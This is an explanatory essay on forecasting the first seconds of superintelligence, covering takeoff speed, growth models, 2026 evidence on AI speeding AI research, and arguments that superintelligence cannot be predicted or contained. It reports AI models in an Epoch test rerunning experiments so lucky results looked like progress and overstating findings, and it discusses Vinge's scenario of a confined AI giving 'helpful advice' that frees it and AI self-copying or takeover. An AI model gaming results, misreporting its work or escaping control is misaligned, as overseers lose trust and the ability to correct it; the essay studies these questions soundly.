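# Predicting the first seconds of superintelligence, and why such predictions are hard to test

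## What is being predicted, and why the first seconds?

Superintelligence usually means an artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. None exists as of December 2026, but for sixty years people have been predicting when one will arrive, how quickly it will surpass its makers, and what it will do. Some of the boldest predictions concern the moments just after an AI first passes human ability.

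The idea in its modern form comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. His essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often dated 1965) begins with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. By "ultraintelligent" he meant a machine that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

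The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word "superintelligence" its current meaning. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he defined it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines it similarly, as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

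The book also asks how long an AI would take to get from roughly human ability to superintelligence. The takeoff speed is how quickly this transition happens. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, lists Bostrom's three cases: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom used a simple model of growth to argue that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he did not rule out a slow one. *Superintelligence 6* finds his argument unpersuasive.

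Speed in this sense refers to change in the AI's own level of intelligence, which may differ from the change people see in the world around them, as *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) points out. A whole takeoff could happen inside one company's data center while life outside went on as usual. Other researchers measure takeoff by its effects on the outside world. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organization RAND, cites the researcher Paul Christiano, who calls a takeoff slow if the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. That is still extremely fast by historical standards, so two people who both predict a "slow" takeoff can expect quite different things.

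The "first seconds" are the moments after an AI crosses some threshold, wherever one puts it. They are too short to be the transition itself, since even Bostrom's fast takeoff lasts at least minutes.

### Why the first moments draw attention

One reason to focus on the first seconds is that we may know too little to predict what follows. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), a talk that the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave at a NASA-sponsored symposium, describes the Singularity as a point where existing models of the world have to be thrown away. He thought writers of technically careful science fiction had felt it first. They had once been able to set their wildest inventions millions of years ahead, but now their most diligent extrapolations soon ran into "an opaque wall across the future". He argued that once something smarter than people drives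 progress, progress speeds up, and part of that progress is making still smarter things. The old rules might go "in the blink of an eye". He wrote that he had only analogies to offer for what would come a month or two later, or even a day or two later. Bostrom and others have replied that a good deal would remain predictable.

The other reason is that a mistake about an AI's early actions would be permanent if those actions could not be undone. They might be irreversible if the AI had what Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage", which *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of his argument, defines as enough technological advantage for complete world domination. Takeoff speed matters because it determines how long people have to notice and respond. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff* observes that in a gradual transition, people may get the chance to step in when an early system turns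 out to have a design flaw. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) says that a fast takeoff would leave very little time to solve the problem of control if nobody had solved it beforehand, but concedes that such a takeoff may be unachievable. The worry about permanent mistakes leads to the one-try claim, that safety methods can be tested only before the transition but must work the first time after it.

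A person can accept either of these arguments without the other, because an unforeseeable event may be easy to repair and a permanent one may be foreseeable in outline. Neither argument is specifically about seconds, and Vinge was mostly thinking in days and months. Seconds are the extreme case because nobody could watch, think and respond before they were over.

### No agreed second zero

The first seconds of superintelligence have no agreed starting point, partly because definitions of the term differ and partly because real AI systems do not improve at everything at the same rate.

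Definitions of superintelligence differ. Bostrom wrote in 1998 that companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences. He argued that although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects, and they do many things worse than a single brain (one cannot hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community). *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, characterizes a superintelligence as a system more capable than large organizations of humans, which is a far higher bar than beating the best individual. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of firms, scores people and AIs on competence and coordination. It reserves "superintelligent" for an AI that dominates every average of abilities an all-human firm could reach. An AI that beat everyone at every productive task but coordinated poorly would count only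 as "supercompetent".

The strictest version is Yudkowsky's, in *Superintelligent*, an encyclopedia entry that grades machine performance separately in each domain, from subhuman up to optimal. A superintelligence has to be better than all humans by a significant margin in every cognitive domain, except where perfect play leaves no room for a margin. (Nobody can beat a careful opponent at tic-tac-toe.)

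Genewein and colleagues list some of what AI has done in 2026. It has proved that solutions to a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. It has also moved a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and found and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel. Few if any humans could match that record, yet systems of the same generation still do much open-ended work less well than a competent professional. This unevenness is called the "jagged frontier", a name that comes from a 2023 experiment described by Sarma and colleagues. In that experiment, consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within the model's range, but substantially worse work on tasks outside it. Models have improved enormously since then, but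 forecasters still face the same difficulty. According to the RAND review, a system ahead of humans in 80 percent of domains may be very near general human-level ability or very far from it, depending on what the other 20 percent contains.

Because AI abilities can develop unevenly, the first second of superintelligence is hard to identify. Under Yudkowsky's definition, superintelligence begins when the system's last lagging skill clearly surpasses human performance. By then the system, or its predecessors, might have been superhuman at programming or persuasion for years, and whatever made the early moments seem so important could already have happened. Sarma and colleagues similarly note that dangerous abilities may come before general human-level intelligence, however it is defined. Bostrom's growth curve also has several possible starting points. According to *Superintelligence 6*, it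 passes through human level, then "crossover" (where the AI's own work becomes the main source of its further improvement), then parity with the whole of human civilization, and finally strong superintelligence.

The human baseline isn't fixed either. Vinge remarked in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any existing written intelligence test. When anything exceeds "the best humans" depends heavily on whether they may use their tools, which now include AI.

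Even with a fixed definition, the moment would be hard to detect. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when an ability first exists, probably inside the company that built the system, from when it is used in products and when it affects society. They doubt that controlled tests could settle when the broad, real-world abilities of most concern first exist. A developer might learn weeks later that a model had crossed a threshold. Genewein and colleagues also suggest that a series of transformative changes may describe the future better than a single step, in which case there would be many thresholds and no reason to single one out. The question still has meaning, but anyone who predicts the first seconds has to say which threshold they mean and from whose point of view they are counting, which most people who discuss them don't do.

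### Four kinds of claim

Predictions about superintelligence also differ in what they assert, and the differences decide what would count for or against them.

A date claim is a prediction of when something will happen. Good thought it more probable than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. They did not, which counts against his prediction but does not refute it, since someone who calls events 60 percent likely should expect four in ten of them not to happen.

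An action prediction names the particular steps an agent will take. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) gives the standard example from games. The developers of the chess computer Deep Blue and of AlphaZero, a program that plays Go, did not know which move their systems would make at each turn. A forecast that AlphaZero will put its next stone on a certain point is an action prediction. For a superintelligence, the equivalent would be a forecast that it will copy itself to a certain kind of server within its first second.

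An outcome prediction specifies the result but not the steps that lead to it. AlphaZero's developers could predict that it would try to win, and it did win. Vinge made such a prediction about AI. He wrote that if you were confined to your house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than you, then over some years of your own time you would surely come up with "helpful advice" for them that happened to set you free. He did not say what the advice would be, and his argument works without that detail.

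A conditional has the form "if X, then Y". Good's explosion argument is one: if people build an ultraintelligent machine, it will lead to better machines. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed AI researchers and other experts about a similar claim. They asked respondents to assume that human-level machine intelligence would exist at some point, and then to say how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that point, and within thirty. The median answers were 10 percent for two years and 75 percent for thirty. Answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points on the thirty-year question. Müller and Bostrom read the low two-year figure as a low probability of fast takeoff, but a two-year takeoff would count as moderate on Bostrom's later scale. The survey did not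 ask about minutes or seconds.

A conditional prediction is also harder to refute than a predicted date. Good's date has proved wrong, but his argument about what would follow is as untested as it was in 1966, because nobody has yet met its condition.

### How a claim escapes testing

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. Most of the claims above are falsifiable, at least once they are worded more clearly. But this is of little use if nobody makes the observation, or if it comes after the matter is settled.

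The answer to a forecasting question often comes too late to guide decisions. Forecasters say a question resolves when its answer becomes known and they can score the forecasts. Sarma and colleagues warn that the most consequential decisions about AI may have to be made before the disputed questions, including takeoff speed, have resolved. Predictions of the first seconds are an extreme case, because people would learn the answer only during the event that the prediction was supposed to help them prepare for.

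The event also happens only once. If a weather forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of rain on a hundred different days, we can check the forecasts by counting the days it rained. The first arrival of human-level general AI offers no such series, and the RAND review notes that, for this reason, no one has a track record of predicting it. Even if a forecast turned out to be right, we couldn't tell from that one event whether the forecaster was skilled or lucky.

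Vague wording is the most ordinary obstacle to testing these predictions and the easiest to reduce. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising results within thirty years, so Vinge gave dates and wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Yet his abstract also says that the human era will end "shortly after" it arrives, and it is hard to think of an observation in, say, 2040 that would settle whether the human era had ended. Forecasting platforms need more precise criteria that a referee can apply, but according to Sarma and colleagues, such criteria narrow the target and usually make it easier to reach, so the forecast that gets scored may not be the one people cared about.

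Finally, people may not survive to check a prediction, or may be unable to check it. Vinge listed human extinction among the possible results. If a prediction of extinction comes true, no human will be left to score it, so any record of such predictions that people compile will contain only misses and cases still open. Even if people survive, outsiders may not have access to the evidence. The RAND review notes that the best data on how much AI is speeding up AI research belong to the companies doing that research. People might also have the evidence but not understand it. Yampolskiy discusses the possibility of an AI that succeeds by means humans could not have invented and would not understand if they glimpsed them. Even a complete log of such an AI's first seconds might not be enough to tell whether an action prediction had been right.

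All of these obstacles can apply at once to a forecast of those seconds. Vinge's date is easier to test, because anyone who has settled on a meaning for "superhuman intelligence" will be able to score it on January 1, 2031.

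## How much could happen in a few seconds?

The answer depends on two speeds that are easy to confuse. Takeoff speed is how quickly an AI becomes superintelligent, and it determines how much the system at that point differs from the one people tested a week earlier. Speed of action is how much a superintelligence gets done each second, which limits what can happen in the first seconds. An AI might take ten years to become superintelligent and then act very quickly, or it might become superintelligent in an afternoon and then have to wait two days for a delivery.

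### What fits into a second

Present-day language models do much of their thinking in writing, so their writing speed is a starting point for a rough estimate. Suppose that one copy of a model writes 100 words a second and that a company runs a million copies at once (both are round numbers chosen for illustration). People speak at about two and a half words a second, so each copy works about forty times as fast as a person thinking aloud. In five seconds, each copy writes 500 words, or about a page, and the million copies together write as much as 5,000 novels. The copies can try a million different first steps at once, but that total overstates how far they could get with a plan, because none of them can take the tenth step before the ninth. A model also does a good deal of computation that never appears in its text, so a page understates each copy's thinking by an unknown amount.

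A superintelligence might have a different design and run much faster, and writers have assumed very different speeds. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, discusses minds that think 1,000 and 10,000 times as fast as people. Vinge's imagined prisoner thought a million times as fast as his masters. In Yudkowsky's 2008 short story *That Alien Message*, humanity is the fast thinker and lives through half a billion years in three days of its captors' time, which makes it about 60 billion times as fast.

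| Speed of thought, relative to a person | What one second of clock time amounts to |
| --- | --- |
| 40 times (the assumption about text) | 40 seconds |
| 1,000 times (If Anyone Builds It) | 17 minutes |
| 10,000 times (If Anyone Builds It) | 2 hours 47 minutes |
| 1 million times (Vinge) | 11.6 days |
| 60 billion times (*That Alien Message*) | about 1,900 years |

Two people who disagree about the first seconds may simply have different rows of this table in mind.

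But thinking faster does not make signals travel faster. Light covers about 200,000 kilometers a second in optical fiber, and the far side of the Earth is about 20,000 kilometers away, so a question and its answer need at least a fifth of a second. In its first second, an AI could complete at most five such exchanges one after another, though it could complete thousands with a machine in the same building. Copying itself elsewhere would take longer. If we again make assumptions, this time that the numbers that make up the model fill a terabyte and the outgoing connection carries 100 gigabits a second, one copy takes 80 seconds to send. An action prediction that the AI will copy itself elsewhere within its first second would then fail for lack of bandwidth, whatever the AI wanted. A short command avoids this limit because it fits into a single message. What an AI could set off in a second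 therefore depends heavily on what people have already connected to it.

Changing the model itself is slower still. Each training step processes a batch of examples and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, and a full training run takes many thousands of steps. If one step takes five seconds for a large model, the first five seconds allow a single small adjustment. OpenRSI, a 2026 project that tests AI agents on real model-development work, lists 18,432 hours on H100s, Nvidia's data center chips, per run for a task that trains small models of up to about 2.5 billion parameters. Ten thousand chips sharing that work perfectly would need nearly two hours, and finishing in one second would take 66 million chips. Even people racing to train a small model have needed minutes. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes one such contest, the nanoGPT speedrun, in which a new training method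 called Muon cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes in October 2024. Entrants have reduced it further since.

An AI could improve within seconds without further training, for instance by rewriting its own instructions or reorganizing how its copies share work, and nobody knows how much it would gain. But if large gains require training, a superintelligence would be limited in its first seconds to the abilities it had when its last training run ended.

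### Can thinking replace experiments?

Anything that involves cells, chemicals or machinery adds its own delays. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, quotes a typical fast scenario in *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on his blog The Technium. In it, a newly superhuman AI absorbs the internet's idle computing power within hours and works out how to design artificial proteins in a few more. It emails orders to a dozen laboratories, and two days later FedEx delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a device for building nanotechnology. Even in this scenario, the AI spends most of its time waiting for the proteins to arrive. *Foom & Doom 1* reports that in the scenarios common a decade or two ago, the AI's rise usually took days, weeks or perhaps months.

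Kelly thought even these scenarios were far too fast. When asked what would happen the day after a smarter-than-human AI appeared, he answered "not much". He called the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". He argued that nobody could work out how cells age just by reading and thinking about all the existing papers, because the papers do not contain enough data, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. A simulated cell can run quickly, but researchers have to check the simulation against real cells, which metabolize at their own pace. Kelly accepted that a superintelligence would speed up science, perhaps significantly, but denied that discoveries would come in the first minute, or even the first year.

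Yudkowsky had argued for nearly the opposite view a few months earlier in *That Alien Message*. In the story, stars begin to flicker in a pattern, and astronomers record about four million bits of it over six weeks. People spend ten years analyzing this first frame before the next arrives, and by the third they have worked out much of the physics of another universe. Yudkowsky concluded that even Einstein used his observations very inefficiently. He wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, perhaps not as the leading hypothesis but as one "under direct consideration". It might need only the first frame if that showed a bent blade of grass.

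His argument rests on a result from information theory. One new bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining probability, so twenty bits can at best narrow the possibilities by a factor of about a million. A webcam frame contains millions of bits. He also cautioned that repeated information counts only once, and that a bit uncorrelated with some quantity reveals nothing about it.

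The physicist who writes as titotal, in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity*, a reply first posted in 2023, argues in effect that these restrictions sink the example. The AI might infer from a few frames that objects exist in three dimensions and that this one is accelerating. After that, each new frame mostly repeats the last. What the AI would need to see is that masses attract each other, and a webcam cannot show it. Two 100-gram apples half a meter apart pull on each other with a force of less than three trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on each with about 0.02 newtons, billions of times more. (The post then makes the apples' acceleration about ten times too small, because it doesn't divide the force by their mass. With the correction, each apple moves about a billionth of a meter in ten seconds, which leaves the conclusion intact.)

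Two apples falling side by side seem to be evidence against Newton's theory of gravity, since both accelerate downward and neither visibly moves toward the other. To reach the right theory, the AI would have to suppose that an object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than an apple lies out of view. It could also explain the same frames by supposing that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship, or that the ground simply pulls on everything. Finally, titotal reveals that the sample pictures of the apple and the grass are computer graphics, made with software that contains neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's.

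The two are partly arguing about different claims. Yudkowsky said that the AI would think of general relativity, while titotal attacks the claim that it would judge the theory likely, and acknowledges that this is an interpretation. Yudkowsky may well be right on the weaker reading, because an AI that can list every simple law of physics will list general relativity too. But the list would contain many other laws, and to build something, the AI would have to know which of them is true. As titotal concedes, a real AI would not be confined to three frames. It would start with the scientific literature, so the practical question is how many undiscovered answers are already in the data people have collected.

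*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, gives historical reasons to expect that quite a few discoveries are already possible with existing tools and knowledge. People in antiquity had everything they needed to build a hot-air balloon, but none is known to have flown before 1783. Lenses were widespread from about 1280, but nobody used them to discover cells until the seventeenth century. The essay suggests that a better mind might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand, and could also run them faster and in parallel. It cites the Second World War as a human precedent, since radar, jet aircraft, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers were all produced within six years. It estimates that innovation then was three or four times as fast as before the war, but calls the exact figure subjective.

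*If Anyone Builds It* grants part of Kelly's point with an example. A shopping trip takes three hours, two of them spent riding a horse to the store and back. If a car ten times as fast replaces the horse, the trip takes an hour and twelve minutes, and no car can bring it under an hour. In general, if a fraction *s* of the work can't be sped up, speeding up the rest can make the whole at most 1/*s* times as fast. *If Anyone Builds It* then argues that a clever enough planner can shrink *s*. The planner can find a quicker test, run many unreliable tests side by side, or build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is true. Sometimes it can skip the test. Physicists waited until 1919 for an eclipse that would let them check general relativity on new data, but the theory already explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit. A civilization with spaceflight could have tested it in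 under a day with clocks on satellites.

According to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it with lab experiments than with the rest of their work. That fits Kelly's argument, but it is weak evidence about AI far better than today's at planning experiments.

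Prediction is also limited because small errors in a forecast grow with time and more computing soon stops helping, as in weather forecasting. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) accepts this limit but finds no reason to think that people are close to it. It concludes that an AI might become a dominant actor within days or weeks.

Kelly and his critics therefore disagree about whether new physical technology would take years or days. Even the fastest test in the critics' examples takes hours. In the first seconds, a superintelligence would have to rely on what it already knew and on work that needs only computers, such as mathematics, programming and finding security holes.

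### A model of the transition

The best-known dispute about the speed of the transition took place on a blog in late 2008 between the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky. It appeared as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, in 2013. ("Foom" is slang for an AI's very rapid improvement of its own abilities.) Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools help its staff make better tools. The company plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had any chance.

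His real example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed using computers in this way in 1962. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. A few years later he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson thought that even seeing modern software would not have helped them much, because good tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He counted at most three bursts of mutual improvement in history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

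Yudkowsky replied that what matters is "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not, because a better computer mouse helps its inventor only a little, while a better mind improves the inventor directly. Hanson answered that he did not see why AIs would build on their own successes more than teams of people with tools do.

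A simple growth model makes this disagreement more precise. Let *K* be the amount of AI research that has accumulated so far, and let *A* be the level of AI software, measured by how much research it can do per day on a fixed stock of chips. Suppose that

*A* = *K*^*r*

and that AI does all the research, so that *K* grows at a rate proportional to *A*. The number *r* describes the returns to research. If *r* is above 1, doubling the accumulated research more than doubles the software level, and if *r* is below 1, it less than doubles it.

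Each doubling of *K* requires twice as much new research as the one before, but the AI does research 2^*r* times as fast as it did at the same stage of the previous doubling. Each doubling therefore takes 2/2^*r*, or 2^(1−*r*), times as long as the one before. The table uses a first doubling of 100 days and three illustrative values of *r*.

| | *r* = 1.2 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
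| Each doubling, relative to the one before | 0.87 times as long | equally long | 1.15 times as long |
| Tenth doubling | 29 days | 100 days | 348 days |
| First ten doublings together | 579 days | 1,000 days | 2,017 days |
| All doublings together | 773 days | no limit | no limit |

When *r* is 1.2, the doubling times form a shrinking geometric series, and infinitely many doublings fit into 100/(1 − 0.87) days, or about 773 with the unrounded factor. This is Good's intelligence explosion as a formula. When *r* is 0.8, the AI still improves itself without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Self-improvement therefore leads to an explosion only if the returns to research are high enough, and Hanson and Yudkowsky had different expectations about those returns.

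The upper case doesn't justify talk of seconds, even though its doublings keep getting shorter and eventually take less than one. That happens only after about 115 doublings, when accumulated research has grown by a factor of about 4 × 10^34. The model then fits infinitely many more doublings into less than eight seconds, which no physical machine can do. Even a one-day doubling comes only after about 33 doublings, a ten-billionfold increase in research, on about day 765. Nobody has measured returns over anything like that range, and *r* must eventually fall, because a chip can perform only so many operations a second and every task needs some minimum number of them.

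Short doublings would come sooner if *r* were larger. With *r* = 2, a one-second doubling arrives after a 9-millionfold increase in research, which is still far beyond anything observed. A value of *r* modestly above 1 is a reason to expect a transition lasting months or a few years, with most of the growth near the end. Earlier estimates were similar. The researcher Tom Davidson predicted about three years between AI that could do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman AI within a year after that (Astral Codex Ten, 2023).

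### The chips that the model leaves out

The model assumes that better software speeds up research in proportion, even though the number of chips stays the same. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* sets out the objection that AI research depends on experiments, which use computing power ("compute"). An AI could begin by making its experiments more efficient. But as it used up the easy ideas, each new one would take more experiments to find, and with a fixed supply of chips, progress would slow.

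The research group Epoch AI has made the same objection with a standard formula from economics, the CES production function, which describes how well one input can stand in for another. With equal weights on research labor *L* and compute *C*, the formula is

research output = (½*L*^*ρ* + ½*C*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

The number *ρ* (rho) is negative when the two inputs are poor substitutes. Suppose both inputs start at 1, and compute stays there while AI supplies unlimited labor. Taking three example values, research becomes at most twice as fast as before if *ρ* is −1, four times as fast if it is −0.5, and 32 times as fast if it is −0.2. If *ρ* is zero or above, there is no ceiling. The strength of the objection therefore depends on *ρ*, which is hard to measure because no one has yet seen research labor become nearly free while compute stays scarce.

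Better software can also ease the shortage. When Muon cut the training time in the nanoGPT speedrun by about a fifth, the same chips could complete about a quarter more runs. Asking whether such savings can keep up with the growing need for experiments is close to asking whether *r* is above 1. OpenAI says compute could become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks diminish, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* adds the need for data from real-world experiments, and bottlenecks that no one has recognized because they aren't slowing anything yet.

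### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI companies began publishing measurements of AI's effect on AI research in 2026, and the results disagree. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, states that AI has automated some components of AI research but has not significantly accelerated it from end to end. The Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) reports that DeepMind's index of how good its models are, which combines 92 tests, rose by 0.118 points a month after April 1, 2026, compared with 0.091 before. That is about 30 percent faster, but the difference is not statistically significant, so the data fit a modest speed-up about as well as none. The article also reports that AI wrote more than 75 percent of the company's production code, yet about 88 percent of changes still needed human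 work.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, gave a quite different account in November. He told the *Financial Times* that AI models were helping to build their successors and that this was driving the recent leap in their abilities, as Mathur (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, the usual name for this process, a major factor. An executive's remark is weaker evidence than a measured index, though this one is more recent. Both could also be right, because if research is getting harder, AI may have to contribute more and more just to keep progress at its old rate.

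Epoch AI tested whether models could do a whole research project by themselves (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training technique and gave each 3,000 GPU-hours. It compared their results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but this fell to 15 percent after accounting for how much its technique slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments so that lucky results would look like progress, and both overstated their findings in their write-ups. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher but still fell short of the human method, even though it had evidently memorized it. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out both remain bottlenecks.

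Evidence for a larger effect comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems and had unusually deep access to Anthropic. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that AI abilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025 (with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and thought that AI's contribution probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses these redactions and adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

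In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents complete on their own doubles from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of the work of monitoring training runs but only 35 percent of the work of launching them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites such internal data as evidence that AI is much worse at real research than benchmarks imply, and argues that the gap is widening.

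Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, by contrast, now thinks full recursive self-improvement is more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028, according to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026). He based this partly on a test of judgment in designing and interpreting experiments, in which the best model beat human experts at about a thirtieth of their cost. The test did not cover choosing which problem to work on.

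None of these measurements gives a value for *r*. The growth model assumes that AI does all the research, but in 2026 people still do much of it, so a faster pace may only reflect the handover of work from people to machines. A one-time gain from the handover would at first look much like the start of an explosion. Researchers would need to see several more doublings, with AI doing nearly all the work, to tell whether the doubling times were getting shorter. Even at METR's estimate, the largest of the measured speed-ups, a year's progress at the old rate now takes about six months.

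## Can people predict something more intelligent than themselves?

Knowing how much a superintelligence could do in a few seconds would not tell us which of those things it would do. In 2019 Yampolskiy published a short proof that people can never know this in full. He claims that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions by which a smarter-than-human system will pursue its objectives, even if they know the objectives. He argues by contradiction, in four steps:

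1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then that person can make the same decisions.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as intelligent as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, more intelligent than any person, so the supposition in step 1 is false.

Yampolskiy's proof leads to a contradiction only if the person predicts every decision correctly, so it doesn't rule out someone who predicts 99 out of 100. Yampolskiy accepts this, writing that statistical forecasts can still beat chance and that he has shown only a general limit on how well they can do. Some decisions are also easy to predict. For example, if a superintelligence has reason to answer honestly, anyone can predict that it will say 56 when asked what seven times eight is.

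Step 2 is less secure than it looks, because a person may be able to predict a choice only with help. Someone with a copy of a chess program can run it to predict every move the original will make, but plays no better without the copy. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, states the claim more carefully. In domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones, and anyone who writes a superhuman chess program gives up the ability to predict its moves "without machine aid". A reader of the entry objects that a person could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper. That is possible in principle, but too slow to help forecast the first seconds of superintelligence. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person who took a minute over each would need about 380 years to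 reproduce one second of its search.

Step 3 has a gap too. A commenter on the forum post *more on predicting agents* imagines Alice, who favors teamwork, and Bob, who favors independence. Each knows the other's habits well enough to predict what the other will do, but thinks their own approach is better. If Bob is right, Alice can predict his choices perfectly and still choose badly herself, because she doesn't know that his choices are good. Other comments on the post point out that unpredictability isn't a sign of intelligence either. Nobody can predict a random number generator, and a capable player of rock-paper-scissors deliberately chooses at random. Yampolskiy suggests estimating how surprising an agent will be from how much more intelligent it is than the forecaster, but that rule would badly underestimate how surprising a random number generator is.

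So the proof establishes only that no unaided person can predict every action a superintelligence will take.

### Limits from computer science

A second argument for a limit uses the theory of what computers can calculate. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021) starts from Alan Turing's result on the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop on that input.

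Suppose someone has written a harm checker, which correctly reports, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm people. Given any program T and input I, we can build a new program that first runs T on I in isolation and then, if T stops, does something harmful. The new program harms people exactly when T stops on I. We could therefore use the harm checker to determine whether any program stops on any input. Turing proved that no program can do that, so nobody can write the harm checker.

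Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any other program, on input as complicated as the state of the world. From this they conclude that nobody can compute whether to let it run. They also cite Rice's theorem. If some programs have a certain property of behavior and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it. They argue that "displays superintelligence" is such a property, so we might not even be able to tell when a superintelligence has arrived.

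Both theorems concern procedures that have to work for every program, but people usually want to know about one particular program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes. Anyone can predict what it will do. The forum post *design implement and verify* objects to the argument because Rice's theorem applies just as well to the property "adds two numbers", yet engineers write programs that do this all the time.

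A single program cannot be undecidable in this sense. The question "will this program, on this input, harm people?" has a yes-or-no answer, so either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" answers it correctly. Whether we can find out which depends on how hard the particular case is, and we can't learn that from the theorem.

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated undecidability with the "busy beaver", the simple machine of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops. No general method can identify busy beavers of every size, but people can still identify them for particular sizes. In 2016 Alfonseca and colleagues noted that about 40 five-state machines remained that nobody had proved would run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every remaining five-state case with a computer-checked proof, which confirmed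 the champion known since 1989.

Designers can also choose which programs to run, so they could use a checker that is allowed to answer "don't know" and run only the programs it can prove safe. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that such proofs exist only for very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a superintelligence useful enough to help with epidemics or poverty could not be so restricted. CSER mentions a more ambitious proof, which showed that a whole operating system was correctly implemented. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) also disputes the broader conclusion, arguing that Rice's theorem does not in general settle whether people can decide if a machine is intelligent or contained.

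A more serious obstacle is that nobody has a mathematical definition of harm to people. The impossibility proof avoids this problem by assuming that the program contains one explicit harmful command. To prove a real system safe, someone would have to define everything that counts as harm, and theorems about computation don't affect how hard that is.

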